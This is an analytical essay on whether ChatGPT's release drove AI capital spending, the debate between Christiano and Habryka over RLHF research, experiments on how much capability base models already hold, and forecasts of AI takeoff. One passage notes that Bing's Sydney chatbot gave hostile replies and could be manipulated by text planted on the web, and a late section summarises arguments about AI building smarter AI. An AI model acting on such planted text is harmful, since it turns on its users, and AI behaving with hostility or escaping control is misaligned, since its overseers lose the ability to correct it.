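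The growth may be hard to sustain. Epoch AI adds Oracle to the group and finds that capex has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4's release, while cash from the companies' operations has grown about 23% a year. On those trends, capex would overtake that cash around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies would then have to borrow or find money elsewhere.

OpenAI's forecasts for this period turned out far too low. The documents Kahn saw projected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and over $1 billion in 2024. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reports annualised revenue of $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Annualised revenue scales up a recent period to a full year, so it overstates a growing company's revenue for that year, but not by enough to explain the sixfold difference in 2024. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed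 sources, put annualised revenue near $70 billion.

### How a change in perception leads to more computing

Before ChatGPT, judging a language model took some skill. An investor could read that GPT-3 had scored well on a benchmark, but had no easy way to tell whether customers would pay for it. With ChatGPT, she could ask a question about her own business and see that millions of other people were using it too. The chat format and light tuning cost little, but they changed what people who controlled large budgets believed about the technology.

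Competition then made the response larger. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that underinvesting is a much greater risk for his company than overinvesting. As Silicon Canals points out, when every competitor reasons this way, total spending rises before anyone has proved that the demand exists. Three years after ChatGPT alarmed Google, Altman in turn declared a "code red" over Google's Gemini models, as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025).

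Developers can use the money to buy processors, which let them train larger models and run more experiments. Some of the resulting models are better, and they attract more customers and investment. A sudden change in what people believe about AI can therefore speed up progress a few years later, even if the product that changed their minds was only slightly better than the one before.

The size of the effect depends on whether ChatGPT made capex growth start earlier or happen faster. If capex starts at $155 billion in 2023 and grows 70% a year, it reaches $762 billion in 2026, close to what the companies plan. The other rows are hypothetical cases.

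| What happens after 2023 | Capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 70% growth a year | $762 billion |
| The same growth, starting one month later | $729 billion |
| The same growth, starting six months later | $584 billion |
| The same growth, starting a year later | $448 billion |
| 30% growth a year | $341 billion |

A one-month delay seems enormous in dollars, since it removes $33 billion from 2026 alone, but the industry still reaches every level of spending only a month late. If ChatGPT had instead raised the growth rate from 30% to 70%, spending without it would have fallen further behind actual spending every year.

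### The dispute over RLHF research

Many of the people who developed RLHF wanted to make AI safer. But if RLHF made ChatGPT a success, and ChatGPT set off an AI race, their work may have brought dangerous AI closer. Less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

He argued that researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can work productively on harder safety problems, and that RLHF was not yet very important commercially. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered to their profits. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

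Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have created an overhang. People would have kept underestimating AI systems and investing less in them, and when they realised their mistake, spending would have risen faster and from a lower base. He would rather transformative AI came from training runs costing $10 billion than $1 billion, because that would leave less room to scale up at the most dangerous time. If the richest companies could spend $100 billion, for example, they could expand a $10 billion run tenfold but a $1 billion run a hundredfold. He thought effects like these would cancel most of the benefit of the delay, partly because the most valuable safety work needs systems that are close to being dangerous.

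One reader replied that the delay would still be worthwhile if people collectively agreed not to rush afterwards. This is right in principle, but nobody had made such an agreement. The overhang argument has its own weakness, because nobody can observe how steeply spending would have risen after a later start. ChatGPT does fit Christiano's account, since he thought it had such an impact because people's beliefs about language models lagged so far behind the models' abilities.

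His main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka thought that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models. He also thought that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, with an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he called the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He did not think others would soon have done the same, because Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF training. He discounted Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI.

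ChatGPT had a better base model than GPT-3, as Christiano pointed out, so the claim that little else separated the two was mistaken. He also credited the conversational training and the ease of access, and thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He expected that Schulman's team would have built something equally good without the earlier safety research. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have dropped the work if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation.

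Habryka and Christiano were closer on the numbers than they first seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI in 2023, which he guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano then said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2% to 5% of that total. He estimated that without ChatGPT's release, very advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to be aimed more directly at such systems and thought ChatGPT might have made the race much worse. He also worried that it had brought in more competitors and would make regulation harder.

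These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which implies at least four to eight weeks, whereas Christiano attributed a few days to his own work.

Habryka's total for 2023 now seems high. He attributed $100 billion to $400 billion of it to established companies such as Google and Microsoft, but the four largest spenders' capital spending for all purposes was $155 billion that year. Salaries and smaller companies' spending would add to that figure. Still, if the true total was only $100 billion, an extra $10 billion would have been a 10% increase, and the percentage that Christiano converted into weeks was too low.

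Habryka treated Bing's chatbot as a test of this. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious in February 2023 for hostile and erratic replies. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka argued that if Branwen was right, companies needed RLHF to make a product they could sell.

Other readers gave reasons to doubt this. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 did not, even without RLHF. Microsoft may therefore have trained Sydney badly. Users could also manipulate Sydney by planting text for it to find on the web, a weakness ChatGPT didn't share. But one reader suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. That would explain why RLHF could barely change test scores yet still affect whether a large company dares to release a chatbot.

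### How to tell a trigger from a coincidence

If ChatGPT was a trigger, we would expect companies to have changed plans they made before its release. Google's reported response fits this, but Microsoft's investment mostly does not. For capital spending, the best evidence would be the 2023 to 2025 budgets that the large companies drafted in autumn 2022, and Nvidia's orders by customer and month. A sharp revision in December 2022 or January 2023 would point to ChatGPT, whereas a steady increase from the summer of 2022 would suggest that companies were already responding to progress in AI.

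The published growth rates don't show whether ChatGPT made spending grow faster. Epoch AI's figure of 70% a year uses data from the second quarter of 2023 onwards, so it doesn't compare growth before and after ChatGPT's release. The companies also had other reasons to spend. S&P Global (2026) calculates that in 2021 the companies in the S&P 500 index held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capex, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. Some could afford to expand quickly once they saw an opportunity, whether or not ChatGPT first drew their attention to it.

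Companies with a search engine had the most reason to react to a chatbot. BestBrokers' figures show that Microsoft's and Alphabet's combined capital spending rose 210% between 2022 and 2025, while the rest of the group's rose about 132%. This difference would be expected if ChatGPT triggered the increase, but Amazon's warehouse spending, which has little to do with AI, probably held down the rest of the group's growth. Amazon also plans to spend the most in 2026, $220 billion, although it has no major search engine to protect.

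ChatGPT's effect on investment also depends on what would have happened without it. Christiano expected people's beliefs to catch up with the models by GPT-4's release at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have provoked the same reaction, ChatGPT brought the spending forward by at most 15 weeks. At 70% annual growth, a 15-week head start makes capex about 16% higher at any later date. The 15-week limit assumes that OpenAI would have offered GPT-4 to the public as a chat assistant on the same day. If the company had released it only to developers, as it did with GPT-3, investors might have taken much longer to notice.

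## Tests of whether the capability was already in the base model, 2023 to 2026

Christiano explained ChatGPT's impact by saying that people had underestimated language models. This explanation holds only if most of the capability was already in the base model. From 2023, researchers could test this on models with public weights by lightly tuning a base model, or only prompting it, and comparing the result with a fully tuned version. These light methods usually made a base model answer like an assistant, but they helped less with mathematics and multi-turn conversations.

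### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" to the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for the later training.

The team collected 1,000 examples. They took 400 questions with their answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 items from an academic collection, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The requests varied widely, but the answers all read like those of a helpful assistant. The team then tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on them using SFT alone, and called the result LIMA. The examples came to about 750,000 tokens, roughly one two-millionth of LLaMA's pretraining data.

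Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They preferred LIMA's answer, or saw no significant difference, in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so raters preferred GPT-4 outright 57% of the time. The systems also had different base models, and LIMA may have beaten text-davinci-003 partly because LLaMA was a good one. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is fairer, because Alpaca was the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples. Raters tended to prefer LIMA, which suggests that the quality and variety of examples matter more than their number. This result doesn't show that 1,000 examples bring out everything the base model can do.

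The choice of prompts probably helped LIMA too. Many were requests for things like parenting advice or a recipe, where presentation counts for a lot and a rater can't easily mark an answer wrong. Zhou and colleagues wrote 230 of the 300 prompts, and they admit that the people who wrote test prompts had been in significant contact with those who wrote training prompts. They also say LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often led to a weak answer.

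LIMA's training included no conversations. In six of ten test chats, it failed to follow a request within three turns. After the team added 30 example conversations, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. Zhou and colleagues argue that 30 examples can only have drawn on an ability the model already had. Their argument is persuasive for a habit like keeping to the subject, but much less so for the ability to solve problems that take many correct steps.

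### GPT-3 trained on its own instructions

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, tested GPT-3 itself and had it write nearly all of its own tuning data. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time and let it continue the list, then used few-shot prompts to have it add inputs and answers. After filtering out near-duplicates and obvious failures, they had about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked examples, and tuned GPT-3 on them.

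On 119 unfamiliar tasks, plain GPT-3 scored 6.8 on a version of ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference answer. After tuning on its own output, it scored 39.9, close to text-davinci-001's 40.8. The process used no answers from a better model and only 175 written by people, so most of GPT-3's ability to follow these instructions must have come from pretraining. One of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples and found only 54% valid in every respect, so the tuning probably taught the form of an exchange more than correct content.

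GPT-3's low starting score makes the gain look larger than it was. Without tuning, GPT-3 tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and to keep going when it should have stopped, and Wang and colleagues set no stop sequence. An untuned 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 25.7 on the same tasks, but that doesn't mean it was more capable than GPT-3.

Data written by people still helped. GPT-3 scored 49.5 after tuning on human-made tasks from the same collection as the test. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the similar style and format of the training and test tasks, although GPT-3 may also have learned some new skills from the training.

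### Prompts in place of tuning

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used only a prompt, which avoids the changes that even light training makes to a model's weights. The prompt, called URIAL, contains general instructions and three questions with carefully written answers, 1,011 tokens in all. The answers open in a friendly way, list their points where that suits the question and end with a short summary.

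*In-Context Alignment* (2023) had described a similar method that looked up about nine relevant examples for each request. The method raised the untuned Llama-2 13B's win rate against one of OpenAI's models from 11% to 78%. URIAL is simpler because it uses the same three examples for every request.

Lin and colleagues also measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. For each token in a tuned model's answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. With Llama-2 7B, over 1,000 questions, that token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were matters of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

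This procedure makes the two models look more alike than a user would find them, because the base model always had the tuned model's words to continue and never had to begin an answer by itself. Lin and colleagues found the biggest differences in the first few tokens, where a base model on its own might start writing another question.

The procedure also gives every token the same weight, although a single token can decide whether an answer is right. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) show a tuned model correctly totalling a bakery bill at $694. Given the same working, the base model ranked 8 highest for the first digit, which would have made the bill $894. A count of shifted tokens would give this change the same weight as a change from "The" to "Therefore".

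OpenAI's models graded the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama-2 70B scored 3.33 with a simple template, 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after Meta's tuning. But GPT-3.5 scored 4.75 and GPT-4 about 4.80, so the scale hardly separated two models whose exam results differed greatly. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of requests, each with a follow-up. OpenAI gave them access to GPT-4's base model. The table shows scores out of 10 for four of the models.

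| Model | First turn, base with URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, base with URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B, v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

With URIAL, all four base models scored between 7.5 and 8.0 on the first turn, while the tuned versions scored between 7.3 and 9.0. URIAL may therefore have matched the tuned Llama-2 and Mistral because their developers had tuned them less well, rather than because a prompt is as good as tuning. RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's exam scores, but the base version still scored a full point below the tuned one on the first turn and four points below it on the second.

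URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions, which explains some of the second gap. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to each example, the score of base Llama-3.1 8B on follow-ups rose from 5.3 to 6.4, compared with 7.7 for the tuned version.

Zhao and colleagues also traced part of URIAL's success to how the software chose each token. Lin and colleagues had it always pick the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. Under those settings, a newer Mistral 7B scored 6.6 without any examples, compared with 7.0 with URIAL. When the software instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, a base model occasionally produces an unlikely one, and the rest of the answer goes wrong. The tuned model did about equally well under every setting. Some of what looked like inability in base models was therefore the result of badly chosen settings, which users of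 a tuned model don't need to know about.

### Abilities that keep improving with more examples

If tuning taught only a format, its benefits should level off after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, checked this on tasks with definite answers. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples, up to about 10,000, in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy kept rising roughly along a power law:

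P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is the model's accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each case. If b is 5, ten times as many examples multiply accuracy by 10^0.2, or 1.58, so a model that gets 30% after 100 examples gets 48% after 1,000 and 75% after 10,000. At 100,000 the formula gives 119%, so the law can only hold over a limited range.

The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors mostly disappeared within 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

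In another test, they tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the maths-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, using the same instructions as in the LIMA study, it chose the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24% of the time. This is a serious problem for LIMA's evidence, because winning a preference test shows very little about reasoning if the judge can overlook wrong answers on this scale.

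It is a less serious problem for the hypothesis itself. Base Llama-3 may already have given many correct solutions a small probability, and training on the 1,000 problems may have raised it, as further training seems to have done for Codex. LIMA's examples were meant for general chat, so a light method could probably get more than 14.7% from the model. Raghavendra and colleagues show that tuning on more than a few examples brings further gains, but the extra examples could be bringing out an existing ability or building a new one.

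The central question about post-training in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) is whether it elicits capabilities the model already has or creates new ones. SFT and reinforcement learning can each do either. SFT on very good demonstrations may teach a model something it would never have produced otherwise, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify what it already does.

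### How deep the changes go

Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the superficial part of tuning's effect. They took base versions of Llama-2, which have dozens of layers, and trained only the last layer, which converts the output of the earlier ones into probabilities for the next token. They trained it to imitate the tuned version's probabilities. Changing only the last layer can restyle an answer, but it can't alter how the model combines information from different parts of the text.

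Changing the last layer alone recovered the whole gain in safety and, on average, 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain on GSM8K. The 13-billion-parameter model, for example, went from 6.6% to 22.6% on GSM8K, compared with 32.4% for the tuned version. Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to better reasoning and use of context.

The size of that remainder depends on the definition of "superficial". A prompt changes no weights, but it affects the computation in every layer. A change can therefore add little information and still affect computation throughout the model.

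Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six base models and their tuned versions. In every model, the classifiers could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with or without a "not". Several base models still answered badly when asked whether the statements were true, and tuning corrected their answers. The responsible weights were in the middle layers as well as the last one. In one of the four models that Laubrock traced, tuning also considerably changed how the model represented the statement itself.

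Post-training can also make it harder to elicit something a model has learned. When Laubrock asked the same models whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, the information was again present in their internal states, but the tuned models' answers were worse on average than the base models'.

### Task complexity

These studies set different tests for the hypothesis, partly because nobody had defined what counts as a capability or as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition based on the length of computer programs. In their terms, a task T consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a score of δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P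 that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

For school mathematics at 90%, that program would have to read English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic with no outside help, so it would presumably be very long. Now suppose that the program can also use a language model's weights, written θ, and that these don't count towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

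The program now needs only whatever it takes to get a 90% performance out of the model, which might be a short prompt. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

If the shortest program for the task is a billion bits long without the model and 5,000 bits with it, the model holds nearly all the information the task requires. If the model's weights are random numbers, the program will be about as long with them as without them.

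The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks have a high C(T_δ) but a low C(T_δ | θ) for a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a cutoff for "low", so they instead measure how the best score rises with program length. This greatly weakens Raghavendra and colleagues' objection, since a higher score may need only a longer program.

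Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contained a prompt, a set of training examples or a small set of extra weights called an adapter. The length they measured included the Python script and everything stored with it, but not standard software libraries. They compressed text with the model itself, so that a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten, so examples that the model already predicts well add very little to the length.

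This puts prompts, examples and changes to the weights on one scale, program length. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. The table shows results for pretrained versions of three open models. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check, such as using no commas.

| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
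|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 7B | English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6%, the best found |
| Olmo3 7B | IFEval | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5%, the best found |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, the best found |

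Without any adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A 545-byte program raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. If the program contained a prompt, the script for running it took up 463 of those bytes, leaving only about 82 for the compressed examples. It is very unlikely that 82 bytes of examples taught the model arithmetic.

The true complexity is probably far below 6.2 gigabytes. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 6 gigabytes, so this "program" seems to be a complete retrained copy of the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made such copies by training on the GSM8K data, whose size they give as about 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training should reach much the same score in about four megabytes. That could still be thousands of times the size of a short prompt.

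### What post-training did to program length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on the post-trained versions of Olmo3 7B and SmolLM3. Lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, made hardly any difference to the score. The pretrained Olmo3 7B had needed programs 500 times that length to reach its best score on GSM8K and 2,500 times that length on IFEval. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to get.

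The measurements support the second half of this claim better than they support the idea that post-training added nothing new. Both models' post-training data included GSM8K and IFEval training material, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the result. A model needs a shorter program once it has learned the task, whether training brought out an old ability or taught a new one. Olmo3's post-training also used about 45 billion tokens, 60,000 times as many as LIMA's.

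Post-training also raised the best score SmolLM3 could reach, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. No program the researchers built on the pretrained version came near the higher scores. A better program might exist, because their results are only upper limits on program length. But the simplest reading is that post-training both made SmolLM3's existing ability easier to reach and added to it.

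The experiments could not measure I(T_δ; θ) either, because that requires knowing C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program that does the task without being given a language model. Such a program could include a copy of the model, so C(T_δ) is at most roughly the compressed size of the weights plus C(T_δ | θ). This upper bound still leaves an enormous range of possible values. The experiments show that a pretrained model can do a task with little help, but not how many bits of knowledge about the task the model contains.

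### How a capability can be present but hard to reach

A safe with a 20-digit combination shows how both can be true. The contents are already inside, and the combination is only about 66 bits of information, but someone guessing at random has 10²⁰ combinations to try. Task complexity corresponds to the length of the combination. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the finished program but not the work of finding it, which took many training runs and a large set of examples.

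Users of GPT-3 had to search for a working prompt themselves. When Webson and colleagues tried ten wordings of one set of questions, only one did clearly better than guessing. That wording was no longer than the others, so the only difficulty was finding it. When people disagree about whether GPT-3 already had the capability, those who say it did are talking about how long the working prompt is, and those who say it couldn't do the task are usually talking about how hard that prompt is to find.

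A capability can also be hard to reach because even the best program is long. The 625 kilobytes that took pretrained Olmo3 7B to its best GSM8K score would take more than 40 hours to type at 40 words a minute. No ordinary user would supply that much with a request, but a developer can easily supply it once through training, after which the user only has to type the question.

This gives latent capability a more exact meaning. Researchers can measure what score a model reaches with 500 bytes of help, with 150 kilobytes and with four megabytes, without settling whether light training counts as elicitation. Two people who agree on all three scores could still disagree about whether the capability was "in" the base model, but only because they use the word "in" differently.

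### Why the results may not apply to GPT-3

The models in these experiments were trained on far more text than GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens. Olmo3 7B had been trained on 5.9 trillion by the end of the pretraining stage that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used, and SmolLM3 on 8 trillion. Web text from after 2022 can also include chatbot conversations and many worked answers, which would make assistant-like behaviour easier to draw out of a newer base model.

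There is direct evidence of a difference in mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, tuned GPT-3 on its roughly 7,500 training problems with worked solutions, and gave the model a calculator. They estimated that the 175-billion-parameter version would probably need at least 100 times as much training data to solve 80% of the test problems. If the trend with size continued, a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many, could also reach 80%. Olmo3 32B, which has less than a fifth of GPT-3's parameters, came within two points of 80% with a 151-kilobyte program.

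GPT-3 had some mathematical ability that a single attempt failed to show. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to choose the best of 100 solutions, and this helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger. Evidently, the 100 solutions included a correct one more often than a single attempt was correct. But this method takes far more work than writing a prompt, and each answer requires much more computation.

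The answer for GPT-3 therefore seems to depend on the ability. Wang and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that GPT-3 could already follow many simple instructions, because it learned to do so from its own output. Probably no method known in 2021 could have made it reason reliably in several steps with little additional training.

OpenAI has not published the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so outsiders can't measure task complexity on either. The nearest substitute is OPT, Meta's open attempt to reproduce GPT-3. If a few hundred bytes were enough to make OPT handle the kinds of request that InstructGPT's customers typed, they would very likely have been enough for GPT-3 too. A failure would be harder to interpret, because OPT may be a worse model than GPT-3.

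## How the two sides of the takeoff debate read ChatGPT

Christiano, who expected AI to improve gradually, thought ChatGPT had made people notice progress they had overlooked. Some of his critics thought an inexpensive change had suddenly made language models worth selling. Others thought the episode had little bearing on takeoff, because only public attention had jumped. The predictions from 2021 slightly favour Christiano, but they were vague enough for either side to cite the episode as support. Among the usual measures, only the number of users may have jumped by as much as decades of earlier progress, and even that depends on how one draws the trend.

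### A backlog of unnoticed progress

In October 2023 Christiano told Patel that ChatGPT made a splash because models had been improving while few people paid attention. Without ChatGPT, he thought there was a reasonable chance that GPT-4 would have drawn that attention, or if not, a later model such as GPT-4.5. The later the public noticed, the less time there would have been before AI that could kill everyone. He guessed that the publicity did more harm than good because it sped up development, but he was glad that policy discussions had started when they did.

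Christiano didn't think the method itself was surprising. He called RLHF very simple and said he had expected somebody to do it at some point, so his own work had mostly made it happen sooner.

Many people in online discussions after the release took a similar view. One wrote that GPT-3 could already do nearly everything ChatGPT did, at least after InstructGPT, if the user was willing to put effort into prompting. Another had seen earlier models and so had not changed their forecast for advanced AI, but said an early date now felt more real. If these people were right, ChatGPT's release supports neither side, because Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what AI would be able to do, not about how many people would notice.

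Capability changed as well as awareness. One user informally tested text-davinci-002 with a puzzle in which two people throw rocks at the same window at the same time, asking whether the window would have shattered if one of them had not thrown. The model's answers to such questions were nonsense about half the time, while ChatGPT handled them without trouble.

Christiano also told Patel that there was hardly any proof yet of AI doing very useful cognitive work, and no trend in such work to extrapolate. His standard was high because Patel had asked when AI could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects a star's energy. But the remark still fits poorly with a belief in smooth progress, because without a measurable trend in useful work, nobody could show that ChatGPT followed it.

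### Davidson's model of a gradual but fast takeoff

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a model of takeoff in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Scott Alexander explained it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Davidson's central estimate is that it will take about three years to get from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with AI far beyond human ability within another year. Progress in this scenario is continuous, but few people would call it slow.

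The model ranks every AI system by effective compute, the amount of computation used to train it, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The largest systems in 2022 had used about 10²⁴ operations. Davidson's median estimate for human-level AI is 10³⁵, with an uncertainty of about ten orders of magnitude. He puts the gap between the 20% system and the 100% system at one to nine orders of magnitude, most likely around four. Effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about four years to close if growth didn't speed up.

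AI progress speeds up because AI helps with the research. In one of Davidson's examples, doubling the quality of AI software takes 4 million researcher-years by the time AI matches people. A company that has just trained such a system could run 100 million copies of it. If the copies shared the work perfectly, they would finish in about two weeks. Davidson's rougher estimate is a month.

The copies may have to wait for work that only people or factories can do. Davidson represents this with a standard economic formula, which in its simplest form is:

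Y = [ a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is the amount of work done by AI, L is the amount done by people and a is the share of tasks that AI can do. ρ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other, and Davidson uses −0.5, which makes replacement fairly hard. If K and L both start at 1 and K grows without limit, the term with K shrinks to zero and Y approaches (1 − a)⁻². Unlimited AI work therefore multiplies output by at most 1.6 when AI can do 20% of the tasks, by 4 at 50%, by 25 at 80% and by 100 at 90%. As the share of tasks AI can do rises steadily, this limit grows slowly at first and very quickly near the end.

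Instruction tuning would hardly show up on Davidson's curve. He counts AI as able to do a job if the system is clever enough in principle, even when a company must first fine-tune it for the task. The InstructGPT run also added only 1.6% to GPT-3's computation, an increase that takes two and a half days when computation grows tenfold a year.

Yet the model contains one sudden change, which Davidson calls "wakeup time". Before it, only a few investors who like risk pay for large training runs. Afterwards everyone realises AI matters, and spending grows as fast as munitions spending in a war. Davidson guessed this would happen around 2034. Alexander thought that date already looked far too late, but he wasn't sure the wakeup had happened, and he expected the real process to be gradual. The largest technology companies' capital spending has since grown by well over 50% a year. If the wakeup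 came in 2023, Davidson's guess for the variable that ChatGPT affected most was about 11 years too late.

Davidson's model is of little use to somebody who expects a new technique to make existing trends irrelevant. Davidson considered a version of the argument from human evolution and judged that the evolutionary evidence would be two to three times as likely in a world where a technique could do this within months. He therefore moved slightly towards the view that takeoff would be sudden, but he didn't include the possibility in his curve.

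### The view that a cheap change released a large ability

Habryka came closest to reading ChatGPT as a missing piece. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalled Christiano once arguing that if the lack of RLHF were really holding back sales, more commercially minded researchers would already have been working on it, and since they weren't, it probably wasn't. Habryka thought ChatGPT had shown this argument to be wrong, though he said he might be misremembering it. The argument closely resembles what Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021, that leading teams would already have made the easy improvements.

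Christiano answered that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that the underlying models were weak. He traced the disagreement to a general difference in outlook. He tends to think that fundamentals determine how a technology develops, while Habryka gives more weight to chance and particular decisions.

Habryka also guessed how much each step had increased investment. He ranked GPT-2 to GPT-3 first, GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT second, and GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 a distant third. If he was right, investors responded least to a new base model that greatly improved some test scores. Both believers in a missing piece and people who think that only attention jumped can cite this ordering.

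Yudkowsky had not based much of his case on language models. In 2021 the researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether GPT-3's "shallow pattern-memorisation" was evidence for Christiano's view over his own. He answered, according to the transcript by Ngo and Yudkowsky, that it was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, which seemed close to Christiano's. In a 2023 interview he denied claiming that the systems of the day were dangerous.

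Yudkowsky returned to the idea of a missing piece in 2025, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares. They write in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* that recent progress informs their views but that ChatGPT did not cause their worries. Another page, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, suggests that a dozen factors could be the missing piece, and that whichever laboratory found it would pull away from the others, as humans pulled away from other animals. The page also names AI that builds smarter AI as a possible threshold. On this view, the decisive piece is still to come, and ChatGPT was at most a small example of one. The page adds that such thresholds matter little to the book's main argument, which is that superintelligence would kill everyone however quickly it arrived.

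### How the earlier predictions did

| Prediction | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker versions go on sale before good ones | Christiano | AI Dungeon, Copilot and InstructGPT came before ChatGPT |
| Developers add a very helpful ingredient early | Christiano | OpenAI first sold GPT-3 untuned, then offered a tuned version within a year |
| Release dates set the size of the steps people see | Christiano | The public got a new base model, RLHF and a chat window together |
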